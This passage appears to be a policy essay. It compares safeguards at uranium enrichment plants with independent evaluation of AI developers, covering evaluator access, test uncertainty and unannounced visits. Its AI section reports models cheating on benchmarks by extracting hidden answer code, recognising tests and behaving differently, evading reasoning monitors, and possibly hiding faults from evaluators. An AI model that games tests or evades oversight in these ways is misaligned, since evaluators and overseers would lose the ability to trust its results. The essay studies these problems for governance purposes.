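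The load cells were the weak point because they belong to the operator, so Goldston and colleagues recommended that the IAEA also develop flow meters that it could keep under its own seal. Gordon and colleagues had met a similar problem in 1981, when they considered monitors that the operator would install. For the cascade hall, Goldston and colleagues suggested cameras whose software would report that the pipework had changed without sending out a picture of it.

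To protect the operator, they proposed that each instrument send only two bits of information, perhaps every six hours. One bit would show whether the instrument was working, and the other would show whether its readings were normal or required someone to come and look. If several independent instruments indicated a problem, the IAEA would request an LFUA entry, so it would need inspectors stationed near the plant.

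This works only if false alarms are very rare. The 24 enrichment monitors alone would send about 35,000 messages a year. If one message in 10,000 were a false alarm, inspectors would get three or four a year, roughly the whole allowance at a plant that had agreed to four entries. Requiring confirmation from a second instrument would remove most of them. Goldston and colleagues insisted that alarms leading to entries be extremely infrequent, both for the IAEA's credibility and for the operator's sake.

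### How Georges Besse II shares its data

The fullest account of continuous data in regular use comes from Georges Besse II, at Pierrelatte in France. Orano, the successor to Areva, runs the plant, which uses the same family of centrifuges as Urenco's. Euratom and the IAEA both inspect it. At first they followed the conventional approach of monthly inspections, and Orano had to keep every cylinder that arrived or came out of the process until inspectors had a chance to check it. By Boyer and colleagues' figures, a 9,000-tonne plant handles about 5,000 cylinders a year, so some 400 could be waiting for each visit.

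Orano, the French authorities and the two inspectorates began work on a replacement in 2008. Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues describe it in *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis*. The operator's controllers read the load cells and pass the weights to a shared system every ten minutes. The system also receives enrichment readings from mass spectrometers connected to the process, and each cylinder's weight from the more accurate scales it crosses on its way in and out.

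The inspectorates receive a reading every ten minutes instead of the direct signal from the load cells. The parties chose this slower rate to avoid revealing commercial information and sensitive details of the centrifuge technology. A continuous signal might, for example, show how a cascade responds when staff change the flow. The inspectors lose little with the ten-minute interval. By Boyer and colleagues' figures, a 500-tonne unit uses a feed cylinder about every three days, which would give some 450 readings per cylinder if the unit emptied them one at a time.

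The data then pass through a data diode, a device that lets information travel in only one direction. Euratom's servers can receive data from the plant but cannot send any back, so malware on the servers cannot reach the plant's controls through that link. The servers are in dedicated rooms with no outside connection. Before a software update is installed, staff check it for malware on a terminal that Orano maintains.

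The European Commission's research centre at Ispra in Italy wrote the program that analyses the data, Inspector Studio. It checks that the uranium entering each module of the plant equals the uranium leaving it, and does the same for uranium-235:

F = P + W and F·x_F = P·x_P + W·x_W

The letters mean the same as in the formula for separative work. If inspectors know the weights and two of the enrichments, they can calculate the third. Suppose 5,980 kg of natural uranium goes in and 4,980 kg comes out as tails at 0.25%. The remaining 1,000 kg of product must contain about 30 kg of uranium-235, so its enrichment is 3%. If the operator has declared something else, or a spectrometer gives a different reading, there is a discrepancy to explain.

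The same balance can help detect undeclared feed. If staff connected an unrecorded cylinder at a feed station, the load cells would register its falling weight, and the module's inputs and outputs would no longer match the declared flows. With the mailbox, inspectors could only count the connected cylinders on the day they visited and compare that number with the declared one. Cylinders had no unique identification, so a matching count did not prove that they were the declared ones. Vial and colleagues say that continuous weighing "dramatically" improves the chance of detection, but they give no probability.

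The recorded weights also help to confirm what is in a cylinder, because they show whether it filled at a withdrawal station at the normal rate. A scale alone cannot distinguish uranium hexafluoride from another load of the same weight.

Balancing each module separately also makes a very large plant easier to check. The balance for a 500-tonne module has a standard error of 0.17 SQ a year if the measurements are as good as in Boyer and colleagues' model, so the loss of one SQ from a single module would be easy to detect. The benefit is smaller if the operator spreads the loss over every module.

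After trials during five annual stocktakings, the IAEA adopted the new approach in November 2020. Monthly inspections stopped, and Orano no longer has to hold cylinders for them or disconnect cylinders from the process for the annual stocktaking. The IAEA still takes part in the stocktaking, and visits beforehand to review the year's flow data and afterwards to follow up. It still checks the plant's design and has kept LFUA. The IAEA now spends 60% fewer person-days on inspection.

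### Why inspectors still enter the hall

The data diode protects the plant from the inspectors' computers but does not ensure that the data are true. The weights pass through Orano's controllers first, and the diode would transmit any figures falsified there. Vial and colleagues therefore describe LFUA as a key element of the approach, giving confidence that the data recorded in the inspectors' absence are valid, genuine and representative of the plant's operation.

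During an entry, inspectors check which feed stations have cylinders attached and compare what they find with the record. They also take gas samples from the header pipes for laboratory analysis to check the enrichment readings. The visit lasts hours and the record covers the whole year. But because the operator does not know the date in advance, a falsified record would have to be consistent with what an inspector might find on any day.

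Inspectors still look around the cascade hall. Load cells weigh only the cylinders at the stations, so someone has to confirm that there is no other equipment for feeding or withdrawing gas. A unit closed for maintenance is also hard to judge from flow data, since it should have no flow. Goldston and colleagues expected inspectors to confirm that such a unit was idle mainly by entering the hall, and wanted instruments there partly to reduce the number of these visits.

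In 1983 the purpose of the entries was to find evidence of HEU. At Georges Besse II they also support every conclusion the inspectorates draw from the data. Making fewer entries to save more money would therefore weaken the checks on LEU too, including the check for undeclared feed, which the entries were never designed to provide.

### Different secrets, and a new risk

A visitor to the hall can see the height of the casings and the arrangement of the pipes. The data show neither, but they reveal other things that customers and competitors would like to know: how much the plant produces, at what enrichment, and when its modules stop. The enrichment of the tails also shows how the operator balances the cost of uranium against the cost of enriching it.

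The formula for separative work requires the weights and enrichments of the three streams. Anyone who had these figures and had counted the machines in the hall could calculate the output per centrifuge. An inspectorate with both kinds of access may therefore need to consider whether the same people should have both. If secrets leaked, an inspector could pass on only an imperfect memory of the hall, while a copied file would be exact and could cover years.

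To protect Orano, the inspectorates keep the records on isolated servers in their custody. This seems adequate against outsiders, but less so against an authorised person who abuses access. In return, the company can move its cylinders without waiting for inspectors and has fewer visits to prepare for, which is presumably a large saving at a plant of that size.

The connection also brings a risk of cyberattack that inspection on foot did not. Vial and colleagues call the highly automated plant a potential target for attacks that could cause serious safety and security problems. Concern grew during the 2010s, and the parties had to add stricter protections, at considerable expense, to a system they had designed in 2008.

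Drawing on experience at Georges Besse II, where the data come from controllers close to the load cells, Vial and colleagues think other plants could adequately take the data from their central supervision systems, as long as the inspectorates receive them immediately and continuously. This should be easier to arrange, but it leaves more of the operator's software between the scale and the inspector, and so more places where someone could change a figure. They accept that extra measures, possibly including inspectors on site, might then be necessary to show that the data are authentic. The number of entries and the point at which the data leave the operator's system are therefore best negotiated together.

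### Whether it is good enough

The favourable account of Georges Besse II comes from the people who built the arrangement. Vial and colleagues worked for the French government's committee on Euratom matters, the IAEA and the European Commission. They wrote only a few months after the arrangement began and acknowledged that longer experience was needed. Their description of the equipment is detailed and there is no obvious reason to doubt it, but their claims about effectiveness are harder to judge from outside.

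The 60% saving applies only to the IAEA. Euratom kept its effort unchanged, visits more often than the IAEA, maintains the computer system, and makes physical checks that the IAEA then authenticates. The IAEA could not assume the same saving in a country without a regional inspectorate, because it would have to do more of this work itself. France is still a sensible place to save inspectors' time, because it already has nuclear weapons and the IAEA can use the saved days in countries without them.

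How soon someone reviews the data also matters. The system records weights every ten minutes, but the approach has the IAEA evaluate the year's flows at an inspection shortly before the stocktaking. Entries and Euratom's visits give earlier opportunities. This is reasonable for LEU, which has a one-year goal. For HEU, a record left unread for two months is not much better than a late inspection, even if it contains all the evidence.

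This can go wrong, as it did at Britain's THORP plant at Sellafield, which recovered plutonium and uranium from spent fuel. In 2001 the plant's operator and Euratom jointly stated that near-real-time accounting was fully operational there. Four years later, according to *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014), a pipe leaked dissolved fuel containing some 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium (about 24 SQ). The operator's safeguards staff noticed an anomaly only after about eight months, and Euratom, which had access to the accounts, did not report a problem earlier. The operator then explained that its accounting system was not designed to track material in anything close to real time.

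The THORP case is a good reason to be careful with the parties' own descriptions of a continuous system, even though nobody had stolen anything and the leak stayed inside the plant. Kuperman and colleagues conclude that safeguards fall far short of giving timely warning of the loss of one bomb's worth of material, and that countries should build no more such plants until safeguards can do so. They also blame companies and governments for blocking improvements on proprietary grounds.

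Most of their evidence comes from plants that handle plutonium, so it is weaker when applied to centrifuges. Plutonium powder sticks in equipment and plutonium in scrap is difficult to measure, so measurement uncertainty at a reprocessing plant is about 1%, five times the figure for enrichment. Their evidence on enrichment is about how quickly Iran could produce HEU. They cite a 2012 estimate that, with twelve times as many centrifuges, Iran could make enough for a weapon in two weeks. Inspectors were then visiting about every two weeks. This agrees with Goldston and colleagues' concern about large plants.

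Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had made a more general objection about time. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a paper for a conference of the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center in Washington, argued that the one-month goal for HEU is too long, because a state could finish making bomb parts sooner. It is also too short for diplomacy, since the IAEA has to report to its Board, and the Board to the UN Security Council, before other governments can apply pressure. He concluded that states without nuclear weapons should not have enrichment plants at all. (The same centre helped to pay for Kuperman and colleagues' research, so the two papers are not entirely separate voices.)

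Cochran also quotes a more favourable assessment by Marvin Miller, a physicist at MIT. Miller thought that swipe sampling had dramatically improved the IAEA's ability to detect secret HEU production at declared plants, but that inspectors could not detect LEU made beyond the declared amount. Georges Besse II does a good deal to answer Miller's criticism but much less to answer Cochran's. Better instruments can give warning weeks earlier, but they cannot make the Security Council act faster, and at a plant that could make several bombs' worth of material in a week, even an immediate warning leaves little time.

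Cochran's proposed ban is unlikely to be adopted. Goldston (2025), in *Can Commercial-Scale Uranium Enrichment Plants be Safeguarded?*, notes that most IAEA member states regard enrichment as part of their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy under the treaty. The treaty also requires verification that enrichment is exclusively peaceful, which Goldston calls very difficult. A ban would also close Almelo and Gronau while leaving the American, British, French, Russian and Chinese plants open, which is the inequality that the HSP tried to avoid. As long as the plants exist, faster detection is worth having even if it is too slow in the worst case.

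### More capacity and higher enrichment

Urenco is adding a total of 4.6 million SWU a year of capacity at its plants in the United States, the Netherlands and Germany over about six years, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco expansion plans to fuel nuclear growth* (2026). That is more than the total capacity of Goldston and colleagues' model plant. About 2.5 million SWU a year of it will be in the Netherlands and Germany, where the treaty requires IAEA safeguards.

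Individual cascades have grown too. World Nuclear News' *Milestone for Urenco USA expansion project* (2026) reports that Urenco's 700,000 SWU expansion at Eunice consists of eight cascades, six of them in production by October 2026. That is about 87 tonnes SWU per cascade, more than the combined capacity of the two pilot plants that opened at Almelo in 1972. In principle, one of the new cascades could enrich an SQ from 5% to weapons grade in five days, compared with 18 days for one of those pilot plants.

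Urenco's commercial director, Laurent Odeh, says that the company is essentially replicating its previous modules in the expansion. This should help inspectors, because inspectorates could agree on the instruments and data connections for one module and repeat them in the next, which is much cheaper than fitting them to an old plant. They would have to agree before construction, as Vial and colleagues also advise.

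The new centre at Capenhurst, supported by the British, Dutch, German and American governments, gives the IAEA a place to develop those instruments. World Nuclear News' *IAEA Centre of Excellence launched at Capenhurst* describes it as the only facility of its kind in the world. In January 2026, Nuclear News' *IAEA, PNNL test new uranium enrichment monitor* reported that a prototype sensor that measures the enrichment of uranium gas would soon go there for testing. Developers can try an instrument at the centre without disturbing production. Operators may still want a trial at a working plant before they accept an instrument, as the delegates at Chester did.

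Much remains to be developed. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) includes better safeguards for enrichment plants among the 17 capabilities for which the agency most needs outside support. Its longer list includes real-time detection of HEU production, a way to measure gas flow in cascades without intruding on the process, faster detection of tampering with unattended instruments, and more staff expertise on centrifuge plants. Goldston and colleagues had asked for a flow meter ten years earlier. The IAEA's regular budget pays for inspections, but new equipment relies heavily on voluntary contributions, so progress will depend partly on which governments contribute.

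Some operators are moving beyond the enrichment levels for which the 1983 terms were written. The industry calls uranium enriched to between 5 and 10% LEU+, and uranium enriched up to 20% high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU. In September 2025, American regulators authorised the Eunice plant to enrich up to 10%, and the plant has now filled its first commercial cylinder of LEU+ (World Nuclear News, *Urenco USA marks first commercial LEU+ production*, 2026). In November 2026, Urenco agreed to enrich uranium to HALEU levels for the Swedish reactor developer Blykalla (World Nuclear News, *Urenco, Blykalla sign HALEU deal*, 2026).

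LFUA covers only plants that declare an enrichment of 5% or less. If Almelo or Gronau began to make LEU+, which is enriched above 5%, the parties would have to extend the arrangement or negotiate another. The IAEA would have a stronger position than in 1983, because the model agreement already gives it more inspection days and shorter notice above 5%. But under that agreement, the parties would still have to negotiate access to the cascade hall.

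Higher enrichment also weakens the tests that inspectors use in the hall. The go/no-go measurement works because ordinary fuel is so far below 20%. Goldston and colleagues put the accuracy of the online monitor's uranium-235 measurement at a few percent. With an error of 3%, gas at 19.75% could easily read anywhere from 19.2 to 20.3%, so inspectors could not use the monitor to determine whether the plant had crossed 20%. Swipes would also lose some of their value, because a particle at 15% is strong evidence of a violation at a plant that makes 5% fuel but would be normal at a HALEU plant.

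## How far AI developers resemble centrifuge operators

Companies that train the most capable AI models, like enrichment companies, face outsiders who want to know whether their product is safe, and a thorough check could expose what makes it valuable. For AI developers, these outsiders are evaluators, organizations that test a developer's models or inspect its practices. The developers' most valuable secret is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, whereas a rival who learned something about a centrifuge still had to build one.

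Limited-frequency unannounced access (LFUA) suited centrifuge plants for five reasons. Inspectors could measure whether uranium was highly enriched, and they could find highly enriched uranium without seeing a centrifuge rotor. Any changes to the pipework would still be there after the two-hour delay before access. The time needed to make a bomb set a deadline for detection. Competing technology holders also accepted the same terms. Whether these conditions hold at an AI developer depends largely on what the evaluator is inspecting.

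### The case for the comparison and the case against

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) made a detailed early case for optimism about a narrow kind of agreement. States would set rules for training large models on thousands of specialised chips and check compliance through mechanisms built into the chips, such as a tamper-evident log of what each chip has done. Nuclear negotiators had raised objections, mainly about secrecy, cost and the lack of precedent, and Baker considered how serious each would be for AI. Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, none would be harder to manage than problems that some nuclear agreement had already overcome.

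Part of the evidence comes from centrifuge plants, where states accepted inspectors and cameras near sensitive designs, though usually not cameras inside the cascade halls. Baker also found that every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA began by inspecting research reactors and took decades to extend inspections to undeclared sites.

Baker also listed differences. Enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can collect, and AI has no obvious equivalent. Nuclear inspectors have never had to judge software. Baker did not settle how much sensitive information an AI inspector would need to see, which is the most important question for a comparison with LFUA.

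Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accepted that many of the ideal technical methods were not yet feasible, but argued that more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, could often replace them. At enrichment plants, by contrast, instruments have replaced some visits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies a weakness in access rights that depend on an accusation. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows states to demand "challenge inspections", but nobody has ever conducted one. This favours routine visits, which require no accusation.

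*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports both Baker's optimism and the doubts of authors who do not expect AI checks to become as robust as nuclear ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives a strong reason for doubt. Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, but no comparable method can detect that an AI system will cause harm before it does. Researchers are learning to interpret a model's internal workings, but they cannot yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

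The optimists are mostly discussing data centres, which contain countable chips and use a lot of electricity, while the sceptics are mostly discussing traits such as a model's tendency to deceive people, which has no physical measure.

### What there is to inspect and what there is to hide

An evaluator could inspect at least five things, and each would require seeing different secrets. No agreed list of violations exists, so the table gives examples.

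| Object | Possible violation | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| A finished model's capabilities | Releasing a model above an agreed danger threshold | To question the model, including a version without safeguards |
| A finished model's behaviour | Releasing a model that deceives its overseers | The model's unedited reasoning, tools that read its internals, and records of real use |
| An undisclosed training run | Training a larger model than the developer declared | Chip counts, electricity use and activity logs |
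| Internal use of unreleased models | Putting a model to work before a required review | Usage logs, unreleased results and interviews with staff |
| Security practice | Leaving weights where an intruder could copy them | Access records, system settings and a view of the defences |

None of these inspections requires the evaluator to take a copy of the weights, although tools that examine a model's internals have to run on the weights. The evaluator needs to see training methods and data mainly when checking for an undisclosed training run or judging how a model came to behave as it does. An evaluator inspecting internal use will unavoidably see unreleased results. Customers' data can usually stay hidden, except where the evaluator wants to know how a model behaves in ordinary work.

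In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives two reasons for keeping safety information from the public. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as information on computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The IAEA gave much the same reasons for protecting centrifuges.

### How evaluators get access now

METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced models, worked under several sets of terms in 2026. In June, it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement (METR, 2026). In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed one part of Anthropic's account of the dangers of its own models. METR had much wider access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). SecureBio, an evaluator that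 specialises in biological risks, reported on OpenAI's latest flagship model in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

| Evaluation | What the evaluator had | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Remote access to the final model and a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI reviewed and approved the text |
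| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic's report | The internal version of the report only | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
| METR on the pace of research at Anthropic | Internal data, the private risk report and interviews | Anthropic could redact, and METR could disclose that it had |
| SecureBio on GPT-6.2 Astra | Several versions, with and without safeguards | SecureBio chose its own methods and published a report after release |

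SecureBio got access on 26 October, reported its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the work at Anthropic took 11 weeks and included about 15 employee interviews, but without unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

None of these accounts describes anything like an unannounced entry. The evaluators worked by arrangement, on material that the developer supplied, including the developer's own statements. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" raised METR's confidence in its tests of GPT-5. At a centrifuge plant, the equivalent would be the design information that a state submits, which inspectors then compare with the cascade hall.

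A developer can also withdraw access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested several Anthropic models in 2026, including Claude Opus 5. But eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the company did not give the institute access to Mythos 5.1, the next version of its most capable model, before release. It had let the institute test Mythos 5 even when only selected American organisations could use that model. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), AISI's work appears again in the system card for Mythos 5.2. A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also list alignment tests by AISI and by Apollo Research, another outside evaluator. In these cases, the company being tested publishes the evaluator's findings.

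The terms are improving. In October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Jurkovic and colleagues expected future work like theirs to be done under different terms.

Deeper access has already let outsiders reach a judgement they could hardly have reached from a developer's public report alone. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up the company's research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*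 (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Whether anyone can measure the violation

The 20% line between LEU and HEU is a convention, but everyone accepts it and a laboratory can tell which side a sample falls on. The closest equivalent in AI is a finished model's capabilities, which can be tested. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, scores about 61% on SecureBio's virology test, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. But a score is only a violation if someone has set a limit, and Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have put Mythos 5.2 over its next biological threshold.

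The measurements can also be very uncertain. METR tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and an enrichment measurement with that much uncertainty could not distinguish reactor fuel enriched to 4% from weapons uranium enriched to 90%.

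METR considered none of these figures robust, but it still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this partly on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. Like the go/no-go test on a header pipe, this kind of assessment works when the true value is far from the threshold, and it will work less well as models approach the thresholds.

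Some behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, is easy to measure. SecureBio asked an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra for help in evading the screening of DNA orders. With the separate biological filters switched off, the model refused only 2.1% of the requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated version, which refused them all. A tendency to undermine human control is much harder to test for, because nobody can list in advance the situations in which it would appear. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Companies rarely make standard claims that an evaluator could prove false, and it is hard to tell whether training has just taught a model to do well on the tests.

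This gap is more serious than the one the HSP faced, because the American engineers of 1981 knew what they were looking for, even though they did not know whether their instruments would work.

Of the other objects, an undisclosed training run suits measurement best, because an agreement could limit computing power and inspectors could compare that limit with the chips and electricity in use. An evaluator can also check much of a company's security practice, such as who can copy the weights. For internal use, an evaluator can fairly easily establish whether a model went into service before its review, but the effect is hard to measure. According to Lorica, METR estimated a speed-up of about twofold at Anthropic, but the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models.

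### When the model recognises the test

A language model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Centrifuge plants have no direct equivalent, because uranium gives off the same radiation whether or not an inspector is present. The nearest is an operator who learns the date of an unannounced visit, but a model test can mislead even when the developer is entirely honest.

Recent system cards suggest that the problem of models recognizing tests is growing. Anthropic audits its models by putting them through simulated situations, and an investigator with tools for reading the model's internals then reviews each transcript. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found awareness of being tested, linked to a concrete choice the model made, in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier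 models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was also better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

It is less clear how much this distorts the results. In June, Anthropic wrote that the internal representations of another model, Claude Sonnet 5, could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. The 43% for Mythos 5.2 could include many harmless choices. cheema complains that Anthropic published the frequency without estimating how much, or in which direction, awareness changes the model's behaviour, so readers cannot correct for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its assessment that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

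In the worst case, a model hides a fault whenever it recognises a test. If, for example, a test would otherwise reveal the fault 80% of the time and the model recognises 43% of tests, the chance of detection falls to about 46%. Repeating the test may not help much. The formula for unannounced entries assumes that each visit is an independent chance of detection, but a model that recognises one test by its style will probably recognise the next.

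Asking the model does not solve the problem, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness of being tested into words. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) simulated work as a research assistant inside an AI laboratory to look for sabotage of safety research, and also examined whether the models could tell these scenarios from real deployment.

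Good results can therefore be hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR wrote, it might worry more, since they could have learned to avoid detection. It thought a traditional test before release could not settle this, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

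A good argument for letting evaluators inside is that they could examine records of the model's real work, made before anyone knew which days they would choose. Those records show what the model did when there were fewer signs that it was being tested. If an evaluator instead runs a recognisable test, the model can still recognise it even when the visit is unannounced.

### Whether the evidence outlasts the delay

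Two hours is too little time for a centrifuge operator to restore a cascade, but it is sometimes more than enough for an AI developer to change what an evaluator sees. A finished model is a file that can stay unchanged for years, but evaluators normally reach it through a connection the developer controls, and the developer can switch the model or its safeguards in seconds. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered with two levels of safeguards. SecureBio's experience shows how much a change of version can matter. In that case, being able to change versions easily was useful, because OpenAI could correct the fault before release. A dishonest developer could just as easily show evaluators one version and run another.

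The largest training runs occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. An inspector who arrived two hours after requesting access would still find the chips, but the developer could pause the run within minutes and switch them to permitted work. Training leaves no physical residue like the uranium particles that swipe samples collect at enrichment plants, so the inspector would have to rely on whatever records somebody had arranged to keep. Baker's tamper-evident log could provide that evidence if the chips had it before the violation began.

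Internal use of an AI model leaves evidence that a company could not remove in an afternoon. If its researchers have relied on an unreleased model for three months, they leave code, messages and usage logs, and they remember what they did. METR's interviews drew on this kind of evidence, though a company could discourage its staff from talking.

OpenAI says it introduced stricter isolation for GPT-6 Astra and encrypted the saved copies of the model. A company could not set up such measures in two hours, but in that time it could cancel the access of 200 people who should never have had it. An evaluator would therefore need the history of permissions as well as the current list.

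### Proof without the secret

Weights are the easiest secret to keep from an evaluator. METR and SecureBio were able to query OpenAI's models while the weights stayed on the company's computers, much as a detector measures the gas through a pipe wall. The models' answers also have some value, because a rival can train its own model on a large collection of them (distillation). An evaluator's questions are probably too specialised to help much with distillation, and the developer can count them.

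METR's study of research speed was harder because its evidence concerned computing power, staffing and the performance of unreleased models, all of which a competitor would like to know. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could say which findings depended on the redacted evidence. The IAEA also publishes conclusions without the drawings behind them, but its inspectors can report a measurement that other experts know how to make. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty.

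Tools for examining a model's internals raise a problem that Gordon and colleagues met in 1981. An evaluator who runs them needs access close to the weights. If the developer's staff run them instead, the evaluator has to know that they used the right model and reported the result correctly. A yes-or-no answer on whether a training run exceeded an agreed size would reveal little else about the run, but Baker's optimism depended on someone first developing a way to obtain that answer privately and securely.

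An evaluator can examine security without reading the weights, but will learn where the defences are weak. Evaluators are also targets, and a small nonprofit that holds the secrets of several large companies may be easier to attack than any of them. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near misses.

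Customers' data appear mainly in records of real use. A developer could remove these data before sharing the records, but it would then be choosing what the evaluator sees. Starting with records of use by the developer's own staff would avoid much of this problem, and those records also show how the developer uses unreleased models.

### What would set the deadline

AI has no agreed equivalent of the IAEA's one-month detection goal for highly enriched uranium. Cotra thinks it is hard to put confident limits on the risk from AI even a few months ahead.

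In practice the release date often serves as the deadline. SecureBio's schedule shows that this can work for capabilities and for some behaviour, since OpenAI corrected the refusals in time. Release is a sensible deadline if the danger comes from outside users, but it is too late if the danger comes from the model's work inside the company, which starts earlier. OpenAI says an alignment evaluation must now clear its models before internal use, and the contents of Anthropic's risk report include a review at the same stage. Outside evaluators would have to see a model by then to meet the same deadline.

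AI developers are some way from resembling centrifuge operators. METR published its judgement on Anthropic's mid-July models 16 weeks later, on 5 November, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 four days after that. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, 16 weeks now bring as much progress as 32 used to. With inspections at fixed intervals, the models would change more between inspections as development sped up, just as a growing enrichment plant makes more material between visits.

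A training run provides a more natural deadline, because inspectors need to find it before it finishes. Theft of model weights leaves no time for detection, because a thief can use the weights at once and copy them without limit. An evaluator can usefully check the defences against theft but cannot expect to detect a theft in time to undo it.

### Rivals on the same terms

Baker notes that the nuclear-weapon states' offers to accept inspection reportedly did much to calm other countries' fears of a competitive disadvantage. AI developers have similar fears. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers.

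AI developers are beginning to receive equal treatment. Anthropic says that companies signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But a pledge to work with an evaluator leaves open what that evaluator may see. METR's published terms at OpenAI in June gave OpenAI a legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on its private information, and METR warned the public not to treat such work as formal oversight. By October, METR had access close to an employee's at Anthropic. Anthropic has opened much more of its business to METR than OpenAI is known to have done.

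Equal terms are most realistic for finished models, since evaluators already give the same tests to different companies' products. They matter most for internal research, where the secrets are worth more and an evaluator who visits several companies learns something about all of them. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess, which deals with one conflict of interest. But an honest evaluator could still remember one developer's latest discovery while working at another. Urenco had a similar worry about inspectors with ties to a rival programme.

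## Drafting capped unannounced access for an AI developer

Evaluators can usually test a finished model by appointment. A surprise visit is more useful for checking a developer's claims about which models it is training, which ones its staff already use, and who can copy the weights. An AI version of LFUA would therefore work best as a check on declarations, much like the mailbox system at enrichment plants. The table compares the centrifuge terms with one possible AI version, in the right-hand column, which is an illustration and not any company's or government's proposal.

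| Term | Centrifuge plants | Possible terms for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Agreed strategic points in the cascade hall | A secure test room, compute logs, the halls that hold the chips, and models in internal use |
| Tools | Observation, radiation detectors, swipes and seals | Search programs that both sides have examined, power meters and file fingerprints |
| Notice | Entry within two hours | Automatic saving of records at once, and entry within two hours |
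| Frequency | 4 to 12 entries a year | At least 4 visits a year, and 8 on average |
| Escort | The state's representatives, who must not cause delay | The developer's staff, who do not choose what evaluators check |
| What leaves | Findings, while sensitive drawings stay on site | A short standard statement, while notes stay on site |
| Anomalies | Repeat measurements, then the IAEA's Board | Repeat checks, a written explanation within 15 days, then a government agency |
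| Parties | Six states and two inspectorates | All developers above an agreed size, and the owners of the data centres they use |

### Where evaluators may go

A developer would probably offer a secure test room first. Evaluators would work there on machines with read-only connections to the company's systems, away from whiteboards and conversations about unrelated research. But because the developer decides what those machines connect to, evaluators confined to the room could not rule out hidden systems, just as inspectors at the boundary of an enrichment plant could not rule out hidden exits.

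The compute logs are the most useful records to read from the room. The software that assigns work to chips records in them where and when each job ran and on how many chips, and evaluators can compare them with the declared training runs without reading any code or training data. To check whether the logs are complete, evaluators also need to enter the halls that hold the chips, pick some racks at random and see what those machines are doing. These visits would reveal where the data centres are, which Baker considers a manageable concern because nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

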